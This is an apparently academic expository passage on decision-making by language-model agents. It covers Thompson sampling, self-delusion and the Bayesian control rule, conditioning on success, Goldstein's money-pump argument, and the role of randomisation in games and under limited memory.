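The formula resembles reward training with a KL penalty, but here the spread of the optimal distribution comes from uncertainty about the rewards. If σ(x) is zero for every candidate, the formula reduces to the average reward, and the best policy always writes the best candidate, just as Thompson sampling always picks the better of two arms whose rewards are known.

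The method's regret bound assumes a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior over rewards and Gaussian measurement noise. One part of the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds if there are not too many independent facts to learn. The other part sums the gap between the network's distribution and the ideal one over all rounds, so a network that never closed the gap would lose reward indefinitely. Starting from a pretrained model with a suitable prompt keeps the gap small, because the model already gives sensible candidates higher probability. The method needed fewer measurements than the alternatives, including evolutionary search and ordinary reinforcement learning, on three tasks: improving answers to a frequently asked question, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits.

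### Responding to one sampled opponent

Learning is harder when the unknown quantity is another player's strategy, because the other player is learning too. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that play each other repeatedly and use a version of Thompson's rule. Each agent keeps a posterior over a finite list of strategies its opponent might be following. It draws one strategy from the posterior and plays the best response to it.

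Kang first limits the cost of responding to one draw instead of the whole posterior. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most

D = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the posterior probability of strategy k. D is the chance that two independent draws differ. If the sampled strategy happens to be the true one, the agent's response is the best possible, and otherwise it loses at most 1. With probabilities of 60% and 40% the limit is 0.48, and with 99% and 1% it is about 0.02.

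As the agents watch each other play, their posteriors concentrate and this loss disappears. Kang proves that if every agent follows the rule, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The theorem requires that each agent's list include the opponent's true strategy, that the evidence eventually single out that strategy or others that call for the same response, and that the agents carry out the plans they select. The randomness of the draws does not contribute to this result, but it fades quickly enough to do no lasting harm.

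The theorem excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. In that game, a player who commits to rock always loses to an opponent who responds with paper, whereas a player who picks at random can win as often as the opponent. Formally, Kang excludes games in which committing to any one action, with the others then responding in their own best interest, would give every player less than the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. Lasting randomness matters in these games, so a rule whose randomness disappears is poorly suited to them.

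In the experiments, copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played five games against each other, repeating each game 20 times for at least 200 rounds. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One version of the agent chose an action directly, another predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, and a third used the sampling rule. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium.

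| | Chooses directly | Predicts next move | Samples a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| Specified cooperative equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Specified cooperative equilibrium, payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

For the last two rows, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told the agents to expect their opponents to follow it. All three versions received this information, but only the third had a program that simulated the future under each possible strategy and picked the one with the highest payoff. The benefits of cooperation in these games come in later rounds, so an agent that looks only one move ahead has little reason to keep cooperating.

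Kang presents the sampling rule as a model of what language models do naturally and cites Arumugam and Griffiths in support, but Arumugam and Griffiths had to build their sampler explicitly. Kang's experiments do not test this claim, because an outside program did the planning. They also do not show that sampling was useful, because no version of the agent used the same planning but responded to the most probable strategy or the whole posterior instead of a sampled strategy.

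## What goes wrong when an agent predicts its own actions?

A model trained on an expert's records learns to infer facts from the expert's actions. For example, if a well-informed trader sells a share, its price is probably about to fall. A sale that the model samples itself carries no information about the price, but the software adds it to the text like everything else, and the model may treat it as the trader's. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Related errors arise when a developer asks a predictive model what a successful agent would do.

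### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them predicts the expert very well. Beforehand, it gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens the left box, it gives a 100% chance that the prize is there.

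Now the model has to choose, and it samples "left". If it conditions on this action as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens the left box when the prize is on the left and on the right. But the expert didn't make this choice. The model did, with probability ½ wherever the prize was. Treating the action as an intervention, meaning that something other than its usual causes has set it, replaces both numbers with ½:

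P(prize left | do(left)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The model should therefore still give the prize a 50% chance of being in the box it has picked. Both versions of the model win half the time, so the delusion doesn't affect their winnings here. It can reduce them if the agent has the option to pay to look inside before opening a box. With a prize worth 10, looking raises the expected winnings from 5 to 10, but the deluded agent won't pay because it places no value on looking.

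The right calculation depends on whether the choice affects where the prize is. If an assistant waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, choosing "left" would guarantee a prize on the left. The records would look the same in both cases, so the model can't use them to determine which calculation is right.

Feedback doesn't always correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a bandit problem with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent that didn't know which arm was best imitated this expert for 20 rounds. They ran the simulation three times for each way of treating the agent's past actions.

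| Past actions treated as | Pulls of the best arm in each run | Pulls of the best arm in the last 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0, 17, 1 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Interventions | 14, 8, 12 | 5, 5, 4 |

Six runs are only an illustration, but the odds explain the pattern. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm as it is if another arm is best. A pull of arm 3 is a third as likely to fail if arm 3 is the best arm. So when an agent pulls arm 3 and fails, counting its own pull as evidence doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than any particular other arm (6 × ⅓ = 2). An agent that treats the pull as an intervention divides those odds by three. In one run, the deluded agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it succeeded only five times in the whole run.

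Without feedback, a deluded agent's runs would be statistically identical to the expert's. Each run would settle on a favourite arm, but one chosen at random. The models that kept visiting one of two equally good planets behaved much like this, though a simple tendency to repeat choices would look the same.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, give a general rule that avoids the delusion. The designer supplies a list of modes, each of which pairs a hypothesis about the environment with a policy suited to it. Mode m has a weight w(m), which starts at its prior probability. The agent takes action a with probability

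P(a) = Σ w(m) P(a | m, history),

which it can do by drawing a mode according to the weights and following that mode's policy for one step. After it observes the result o, it updates the weights:

new w(m) ∝ w(m) P(o | m, history, a).

An ordinary Bayesian predictor would also multiply by P(a | m, history), the probability that mode m would have taken this action. The control rule leaves that factor out, so taking the action doesn't favour any mode. The action still affects the update, because the rule scores each mode on how well it predicted the result *given* the action. When each mode always pulls the arm that is best under that mode, the control rule is Thompson sampling.

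Ortega and Braun derive the control rule by looking for the agent with the smallest average KL divergence from one that already knows its environment. Treating past actions as interventions gives the control rule, while treating them as evidence gives the ordinary Bayesian predictor, which is subject to the delusion. Training on the log score with a fixed set of records also leads to the ordinary predictor, so more data or a larger model doesn't remove the problem.

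The agent's behaviour provably converges to that of the true mode if the list of modes is finite, includes the true mode and meets two conditions. One is consistency. If two modes make the same predictions for as long as the agent follows one of their policies, their policies must eventually prescribe the same actions. Otherwise, the agent could alternate between the policies forever without learning which is right.

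The other condition, boundedness, requires the accumulated evidence for the true mode over each rival to stay within a fixed distance of its average, whichever policies the agent draws. This fails if one early mistake can shut the agent out of the part of the environment where it would learn something. Taken literally, it also fails in a bandit with noisy rewards, because chance fluctuations in the evidence grow with the square root of the number of pulls. Thompson sampling does learn such bandits, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

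The control rule can also converge very slowly. Ortega and Braun compare it with a Bayes-optimal agent, which plans all its future actions to maximise expected utility under its prior, taking into account what it would learn from each one. In their task, the reward comes only after k identical actions in a row, which must be A in one environment and B in the other. The Bayes-optimal agent plays A k times and then knows which environment it is in. The control rule draws a new mode at every step, so it plays A or B at random until it happens to play the same action k times in a row. With k = 10, this takes 1,023 steps on average instead of 10.

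Keeping one mode for several steps would help here, as it did for the agents that kept one hypothesis for a whole attempt. However, Ortega and Braun show that this can also fail if the number of steps required keeps growing. Their rule is much easier to compute than Gittins indices, an optimal planning method for bandits with discounted rewards, which took several hours to calculate in advance for a simulation with ten levers. In that simulation, their rule earned clearly less in the early rounds but eventually earned about as much.

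### Language models that reread their own words

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, but the model receives both as tokens in one text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author. The error is small if the text already contains the missing fact, such as when the prompt includes the paper's title page.

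One remedy is what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model samples its own action, which is added to the history. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done, and training scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The model learns to predict the expert from histories that contain its own uninformed choices. But the expert has to respond to whatever the model does, so a fixed archive of demonstrations isn't enough. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from such an archive as an open problem.

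Douglas and colleagues instead trained a model further on the results of its own actions, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never changed, while the other five varied between games and were known only to the experts. After training on the experts' games, a small model guessed the five varying settings and then predicted that the lock would open. The KL divergence between its prediction and the truth was 1.39, and further training on its own games cut this to 0.18. The model opened the lock only slightly more often (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), but it was much better at recognising when it had failed.

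Reward training also uses a model's own outputs, so it should reduce self-delusion in chat models, but they still tend to repeat or compound earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's record of its previous turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were still susceptible.

Inferring what kind of writer produced a text could lead a model to make more errors after its first one. Suppose half of all writers are careful and make an error in 1% of steps, while the other half are careless and make an error in 20% of steps. After seeing one error, a reader should raise the probability that the writer is careless from 50% to 95%, and the probability of an error in the next step from 10.5% to 19%. This is a good forecast of somebody else's text, but a model that samples its own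 next step from it will make an error 19% of the time instead of 10.5%, because of one earlier error.

Other results suggest that self-delusion is only part of the explanation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) finds that over 75% of seven open-weight models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions repeated an error already in the conversation. But some of those errors came from the user, and a user's suggestion can be real evidence. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Even in runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it did much worse than without a draft, while some Nemotron models partly or fully recovered. A mistaken belief that the draft was right can't explain GPT-OSS-20B's worse performance in those runs, so copying or distraction probably contributed.

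### Asking what a successful agent would do

A developer can try to get better actions from a predictive model by conditioning on success, for example by starting the prompt with "The following attempt succeeded". Suppose people choose actions A and B equally often, and A succeeds 90% of the time and B 30%. Then

P(A | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

An agent that samples from this distribution picks the better action, A, only 75% of the time. Its success rate is also 75% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3), compared with 90% for always choosing A. An agent that compared P(success | A) with P(success | B) would choose A every time.

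P(action | success) depends on how often people chose an action as well as how well it works. If people had chosen A only 20% of the time, it would account for 43% of the successes, and greedy decoding would pick B.

Repeating the procedure helps. If the agent acts, keeps only its successes and trains on them, the odds on A triple each time.

| Times conditioned on success | Picks A | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
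| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 89.3% |

After conditioning on success k times, the probability of an action is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the kth power of its success rate. This distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised reward training with the logarithm of the success rate as the reward and β = 1/k. Conditioning once is therefore like training with β = 1, a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the original model.

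In tasks with several steps, the agent can also choose badly because it mispredicts its own later moves. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the agent's records come from players who chose at random, ⅛ of them won with three diamonds and ¼ won after starting with a heart, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. An agent that conditions on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. After a diamond, it would play two more and be certain to win, but its prediction is based on players who usually didn't.

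Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They prove that repeated retraining on successes leads to an optimal policy if the original policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state. In the card game, the chance of opening with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds and four fifths. They also trained a model on every possible game of noughts and crosses and had it move first against an opponent that played at random, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. It averaged 0.57 points, or 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Two rounds of retraining raised the conditioned model's score to 0.83.

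### Luck in the records

Some of the people who succeeded with action B were lucky, so conditioning on success makes B look better than it was. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies this problem in return-conditioned sequence models. Developers train these models on records labelled with the total reward, or return, then ask them for actions that go with a high return.

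In Paster and colleagues' example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Two thirds of the records that end with a reward of exactly 1 contain the safe action, and one third contain the gamble. A model that samples its actions conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17. More data would only make it reproduce these proportions more exactly.

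"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that, with unlimited data and a model able to fit it, an agent can reliably reach a goal by conditioning on it only if the goal carries no information about chance events in the environment. A reward of 1 does not meet this condition, because every gamble that led to it was won. The error is closely related to self-delusion, since the agent treats "reward: 1" in the prompt as evidence that its next gamble will win, even though the developer chose to put it there.

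Their method, ESPER, groups the records so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then labels each record with its group's average return. In the example, winning and losing gambles share a group, so they all get the label −2.5. The table compares ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The highest possible expected score is 1.

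| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a sliding-tile puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

### Can people predict a choice they are still making?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deciding can assign probabilities to choosing each option. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that such probabilities have no proper role in the decision, a view Levi sums up by saying that deliberation "crowds out" prediction.

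In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses a bet to argue that a diner choosing between red and white wine should assign no probability to either order. Suppose the diner prefers red, and someone offers a bet that pays $10 if the diner orders it. At any price below $10, the diner can take the bet, order red and profit, so the fair price is $10. If fair prices measure probabilities, the diner must be certain of ordering red. But then white is no longer a real possibility, and a theory of rational choice has no option left to rule out. Levi accepts that a person could have such probabilities without contradiction, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

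Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that a diner who is willing to take the bet and order red may not be willing to take the bet alone, and could reasonably refuse it if they might still order white. Levi answers that this doubt doesn't arise, because the diner controls the order. Joyce replies in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. The bet seems a poor measure because it pays the diner to order red. A diner with a mild preference for white might take a cheap bet and order red for the money. Levi infers from the odd betting price that there is no usable probability, but the price could equally be odd because bets can't measure this probability.

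Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that strange consequences follow if agents can't assign probabilities to their own actions while deliberating about them. A diner might think in the afternoon that there is a 50% chance she will order red wine, lose that probability when she starts thinking about her order, and regain one after deciding, all without receiving any evidence. The ban would also extend to events other than the agent's own actions. If a man is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is deciding whether to go.

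Hájek also rejects the claim that rational people must be certain of what they will choose. They may doubt that they will choose rationally. Even if they are sure they will pick the best option, they may not yet have worked out which it is. Someone who is certain not to order white wine is also still able to order it. Following Joyce, Hájek adds that people often have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, because they can notice which way they are leaning.

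Some theories make an agent's probabilities for its own acts central to deliberation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) discusses Brian Skyrms's model, in which the agent starts with a probability for each act and uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities. As it deliberates, it revises the probabilities and recalculates, until it is certain of one act or the probabilities stop changing. The paper repeats Simon Huttegger's objection that the result can depend on how quickly the agent revises its probabilities, and that its preferences don't determine this speed.

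Much of the dispute is about whether the problem is having these probabilities or using them. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the view Hájek attacks as a ban on taking such predictions into account. An agent that acts by sampling has probabilities for its actions, since it samples from them. Under the control rule, the agent uses these probabilities to select an action but doesn't let the selected action change its beliefs about the environment. This respects the most plausible part of Levi's position, since the chance that the diner will order red is no reason to think that red is better.

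However, a complete ban on self-prediction would be harmful. In the three-card game, a diamond is the best opening only for a player who will follow it with two more, so a good player has to predict its own later moves. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes a similar middle position about people. It rejects banning self-prediction from deliberation, but argues that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still matters for those who expect to fall short.

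### Are language models self-predictors?

A 2026 proposal bases a language model's agency on self-prediction. On this view, the model has no utility function, only predictions, some of them about itself. Its actions are beliefs that become more likely to be true because it holds them. For example, a person's belief "I will pick up that glass" counts as an action if it reliably leads to picking up the glass, but "The sun will rise" doesn't, because believing it has no effect on the sunrise. A goal is an outcome that the agent predicts but that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty.

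The definition handles some difficult cases well. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a brain chip that lets neuroscientists control the volunteer's thoughts. The neuroscientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, so the volunteer predicts the walk without having decided on it. The chip causes the walk whether or not the volunteer predicts it, so the prediction doesn't count as an action. The proposal also offers a natural account of agents that stick to an early choice. A model that expects to keep visiting Planet X visits it, and each visit strengthens the expectation.

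But the proposal doesn't explain why an agent would choose well. In the game with the 70% blue pack, "I will say blue" and "I will say red" both make themselves true. If a model says "blue" with probability q and predicts this correctly, its expected log score for predicting its own actions is

q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Suppose an agent says "blue" with probability q and "red" otherwise, and predicts its own answer with the same probabilities. Its expected log score for that prediction is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is −0.61 at q = 0.7 and reaches its maximum of 0 at both q = 0 and q = 1. Reducing errors in self-prediction therefore favours consistent answers, but always saying "red" is as predictable as always saying "blue", even though "red" is right only 30% of the time.

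Training may well have taught chat models to predict that they will act competently, which would lead such a model to predict that it will say "blue". The training would then explain the good choice, and self-prediction would only be how the model applies what it learned.

The experiments with invented histories on Gemma 2 come close to testing this. The smallest model nearly always kept pressing the button repeated in its history, even when that button gave a low reward, as a model would if it predicted its own behaviour from its record. The largest model seldom did. It might have been predicting what a good player would do next, but reward is the only measure of a good player in these games.

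## Can it be rational to choose at random?

An agent that acts alone and maximises expected utility never gains by choosing at random. Randomising between actions has an expected utility equal to the average of theirs, which cannot exceed that of the best action. The agent can still flip a coin between equally good options. Language models usually sample what they write, and one philosopher concludes that they can never be fully rational. However, the proof that an agent should always take a best action rests on assumptions that sometimes fail, and an agent may then need to randomise to do well.

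### What the proof assumes

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out the main conditions under which randomising never helps, even for an agent that is still learning. The agent must have a probability for each possible state of the world, and the state must not depend on how the agent chooses. The agent must also be able to carry out whichever plan looks best, which may require it to remember what it has already done. Thompson sampling saves calculation, but an agent with unlimited computing power could plan the best sequence of experiments without random draws.

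*On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) describes randomising as choosing to know less about one's own action than one could. Someone who flips a coin to choose between two equally good flights is just as happy after the flip as before. But someone who strictly prefers flipping the coin to taking either flight will be disappointed by either result.

In Zollman's example, a traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Suppose a short connection is worth 1 if the first flight is on time and 0 if it is late, while a long connection is worth 0.2 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late.

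| Choice | Expected utility if delay has a 20% chance | If delay has a 70% chance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short connection | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long connection | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The coin is best by this rule. But if it lands on "short", the traveller's lowest expected utility drops to 0.30, and flipping again is best by the same rule. A parent who flips a coin to decide which child's event to attend has a similar problem, because the children had equal chances before the flip but don't get equal treatment after it. Zollman therefore finds these arguments for randomising hard to accept.

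### Goldstein's argument against next-word predictors

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that a system that selects words by their probability will inevitably make conflicting choices. The argument has two premises about the token probabilities of an ideal model. The first, semantic coherence, is that the probabilities of answers follow from the probabilities of the propositions they express. For example, the model should be as likely to answer "yes" to "Is A true?" as "no" to "Is A not true?". The second, uncertainty, is that the model spreads its probability over several views about how likely events are, or about which actions are preferable.

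Goldstein first constructs a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its probability among three views.

| Probability of the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If someone asks for the chance of A, greedy decoding gives "30%", because that answer has probability 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. For the same reason, it gives "40%" for B. But two of the views put the chance of "A or B" at 30%, so the answer "30%" has probability 0.6, and greedy decoding gives that.

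Now suppose the model trades bets that pay $100, at the prices its answers imply. It buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, so it has spent $40 overall. If A or B is true, it collects $100 on one of the bets it bought and pays out $100 on the one it sold. If neither is true, no bet pays. Either way, it loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views to get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". The first two add up to the third, so nobody could make a Dutch book from them.

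A money pump does the same thing with preferences, using a series of trades that each look attractive. Suppose the model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 to each of B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. The total probability is then 0.6 that A ranks above B, 0.6 that B ranks above C, and 0.6 that C ranks above A. Greedy decoding therefore always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the model will pay a small fee for each swap, a trader can lead it from C to B to A and back to C, and collect three fees.

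This is why Goldstein thinks greedy decoding doesn't solve the problem. It makes each answer predictable, but it picks the most probable answer to each question separately, and those answers may be inconsistent with each other. For the same reason, majority votes among three candidates can have A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

Goldstein considers sampling worse because it can produce cycles even when the most probable answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives 60% to A over B, B over C, and A over C, and samples each answer independently. It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%. So 24% of such triples contain a cycle, although greedy decoding would give the ranking A, B, C every time. A trader could also exploit this model with only two options. If the trader keeps offering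 to swap whichever option the model holds for the other, at $1 per swap, and the fee doesn't change the model's choices, the model will accept about 48 of every 100 offers.

Under greedy decoding, a model that spreads its probability over enough rankings can have intransitive preferences, but they are not guaranteed, as Goldstein describes them. For example, a bag holds three balls marked A, two marked B and one marked C, and a ranking is the order in which the letters first appear as balls are drawn at random. All six rankings are possible, and none has a probability above one third. But A comes before B 60% of the time, B before C 67% of the time, and A before C 75% of the time, so greedy decoding gives the consistent ranking A, B, C.

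### Can an agent avoid the money pump?

Goldstein's examples put each question to the model in a new conversation. In a single conversation, the model can read its earlier answers, and if it has given 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model can work out that "A or B" must be 70%. Goldstein accepts that the architecture doesn't rule out coherence here, and suggests that the agent may be the single conversation instead of the underlying model. That suggestion helps less if a company runs thousands of conversations that spend from one bank account. A trader could buy from one conversation and sell to another, and the shared account would lose money.

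An agent could also refuse to go back on its earlier choices, which philosophers call resolute choice. If a resolute agent with the circular preferences above has already chosen A over B and B over C, it keeps A when someone offers C, even though it would otherwise prefer C. This stops the money pump, but where the agent ends up depends on which choices it faced first. If it had first chosen B over C and C over A, it would have ended up with B. Goldstein leaves open whether such an agent has coherent preferences or whether its earlier choices simply override incoherent ones.

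Strong preferences also make cycles less likely. If a model has the ranking A, B, C and follows it with probability p on each question, the chance of a cycle is p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p, which simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Probability of the favoured answer | Triples with a cycle | Swaps accepted per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50 |
| 60% | 24% | 48 |
| 90% | 9% | 18 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

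Goldstein replies that next-word predictors won't have such extreme probabilities, because training rewards them for matching text and people write varied things about likelihoods and preferences. This is plausible for pretraining. But Goldstein treats later training as irrelevant to the argument, and it matters a great deal, because reward training with a weak KL penalty can make a model almost certain to give an answer that is only slightly better than the alternatives. The log score doesn't penalise certainty either when the next word is predictable. For example, a model that has written out the average of its three views can give nearly all its probability to "21%".

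But near-certainty on one prompt is not enough. Nottingham, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, uses Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes in wording and context, and weak ones, which appear only as averages over many trials. A model that always picks the first option listed is completely predictable, but a trader can sell it one swap after another by listing the new option first each time. The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested had a milder form of this fault.

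Goldstein also argues that incoherent choices cast doubt on whether language models have beliefs and desires at all, though small random departures from stable values would not rule them out. Softmax choice, the standard case of perturbed utility maximisation, produces departures of this kind. It can lead to cycles even when the agent's utilities never change, but mostly among options of nearly equal value. To decide whether a model has stable values, researchers would therefore need to know which options its cycles involve as well as how many cycles there are.

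Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI. That would work poorly against a system that kept a record of its trades, or whose training had made its preferences near-certain and stable.

### Games against an opponent who can adapt

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin. If the coins match, Ann wins $1 from Bob, and otherwise Bob wins $1 from Ann. If Ann plays heads with probability a, her average winnings are

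- a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 if Bob plays heads
- (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a if Bob plays tails.

One of these is negative unless a = ½. If Ann plays heads 75% of the time and Bob finds out, he can always play tails and win an average of 50 cents a round. If a = ½, Ann averages zero whatever Bob does. The same reasoning tells Bob to play heads half the time. These mixed strategies, or deliberate choices of a probability for each action, form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

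The proof against randomising doesn't apply here because Bob's move may depend on Ann's probabilities. If Ann were certain that Bob would flip a fair coin, she would do just as well by always playing heads, and if she thought he was even slightly more likely to play heads, that would be her best choice. As Zollman points out, randomising is attractive mainly as protection against an opponent who may outthink you or learn your habits. The poker player Annie Duke adopted an equilibrium-style strategy against Erik Seidel because he adjusted to her changes faster than she could adjust to his, and she won. Icard adds that someone with no time to work out what an opponent will do, such as a footballer taking a penalty, may reasonably settle for the even chance that randomising provides.

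Only the opponent has to be uncertain about the player's move. Zollman shows this with a simplified version of a poker game that Bellman and Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player stakes $1. The bettor gets a secret card with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while the responder's card is face up. The bettor may add $2, which the responder must match or lose the first dollar. If the responder matches, the higher card wins.

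Suppose the responder's card is 0.6. The bettor should bet with every winning card and bluff with a third of the losing ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. The responder then loses an average of $1 whether they match (⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 3 = −1) or fold. The bettor could roll a die to decide when to bluff, but bluffing whenever the secret card is below 0.2 works just as well. The responder can't exploit this fixed rule because they can't see that card.

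### Agents that can't remember

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver who must leave a highway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember passing the first. Without randomizing, the driver must therefore do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, and neither gets the driver home.

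Now suppose the driver continues with probability c at each exit. The driver gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c², so the average payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The slope is 4 − 6c, so the payoff is highest at c = ⅔, where it is 4/3. A fair coin at each exit gives 1.25, which is also better than either fixed plan.

The driver needs a separate draw at each exit. If he instead flipped one coin in advance to decide whether to exit or continue throughout, his expected payoff would be the average of those two plans' payoffs, 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh draws can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice without being able to tell the occasions apart.

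They also find an apparent conflict between the best plan made in advance and the best choice at an exit. A driver who continues two thirds of the time passes the first exit on every trip and reaches the second on two thirds of them. On reaching an exit, the driver should therefore assign a probability of 1/(1 + ⅔) = 60% to it being the first. If the driver now recalculates the best value of c, for use here and at any later exit, the answer is ⅓ instead of ⅔, even though the driver's preferences haven't changed and the driver always knew they would reach an exit.

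Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. The conflict disappears if the driver decides only what to do now and treats the choice at the other exit as fixed by the original plan. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, since it gets the driver home only at the second exit. Continuing is also worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise find that the best plan is consistent if they treat the driver at each exit as a separate decision-maker.

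Icard argues that limited memory makes randomness useful far more widely. In one example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each time the driver skips one, there is a 10% chance of a fine of 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in total, because wear on the car builds up. A driver with a good memory should stop 32 times and skip three signs. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't do this, but can skip each sign with 10% probability.

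| Rule | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Stop 32 times and skip 3 (requires memory) | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 10% | 27.4 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Always skip | 71 |

Randomness recovers about 70% of what memory would have saved compared with always stopping.

Choosing at random can also help an agent with limited memory learn. Suppose an agent watches a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent can store only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% forever after. This rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, but after 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have landed tails by then. If the agent instead has about a 3% chance of returning to the 99% guess each time it sees heads,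 it stays right at least 77% of the time.

A language model that starts a new conversation for each decision, with no record of earlier ones, resembles these forgetful agents. If a company wants it to inspect four servers equally often, it has to choose among them at random, because it can't take them in turn without a record of which one it inspected last.

### Can language models randomise on request?

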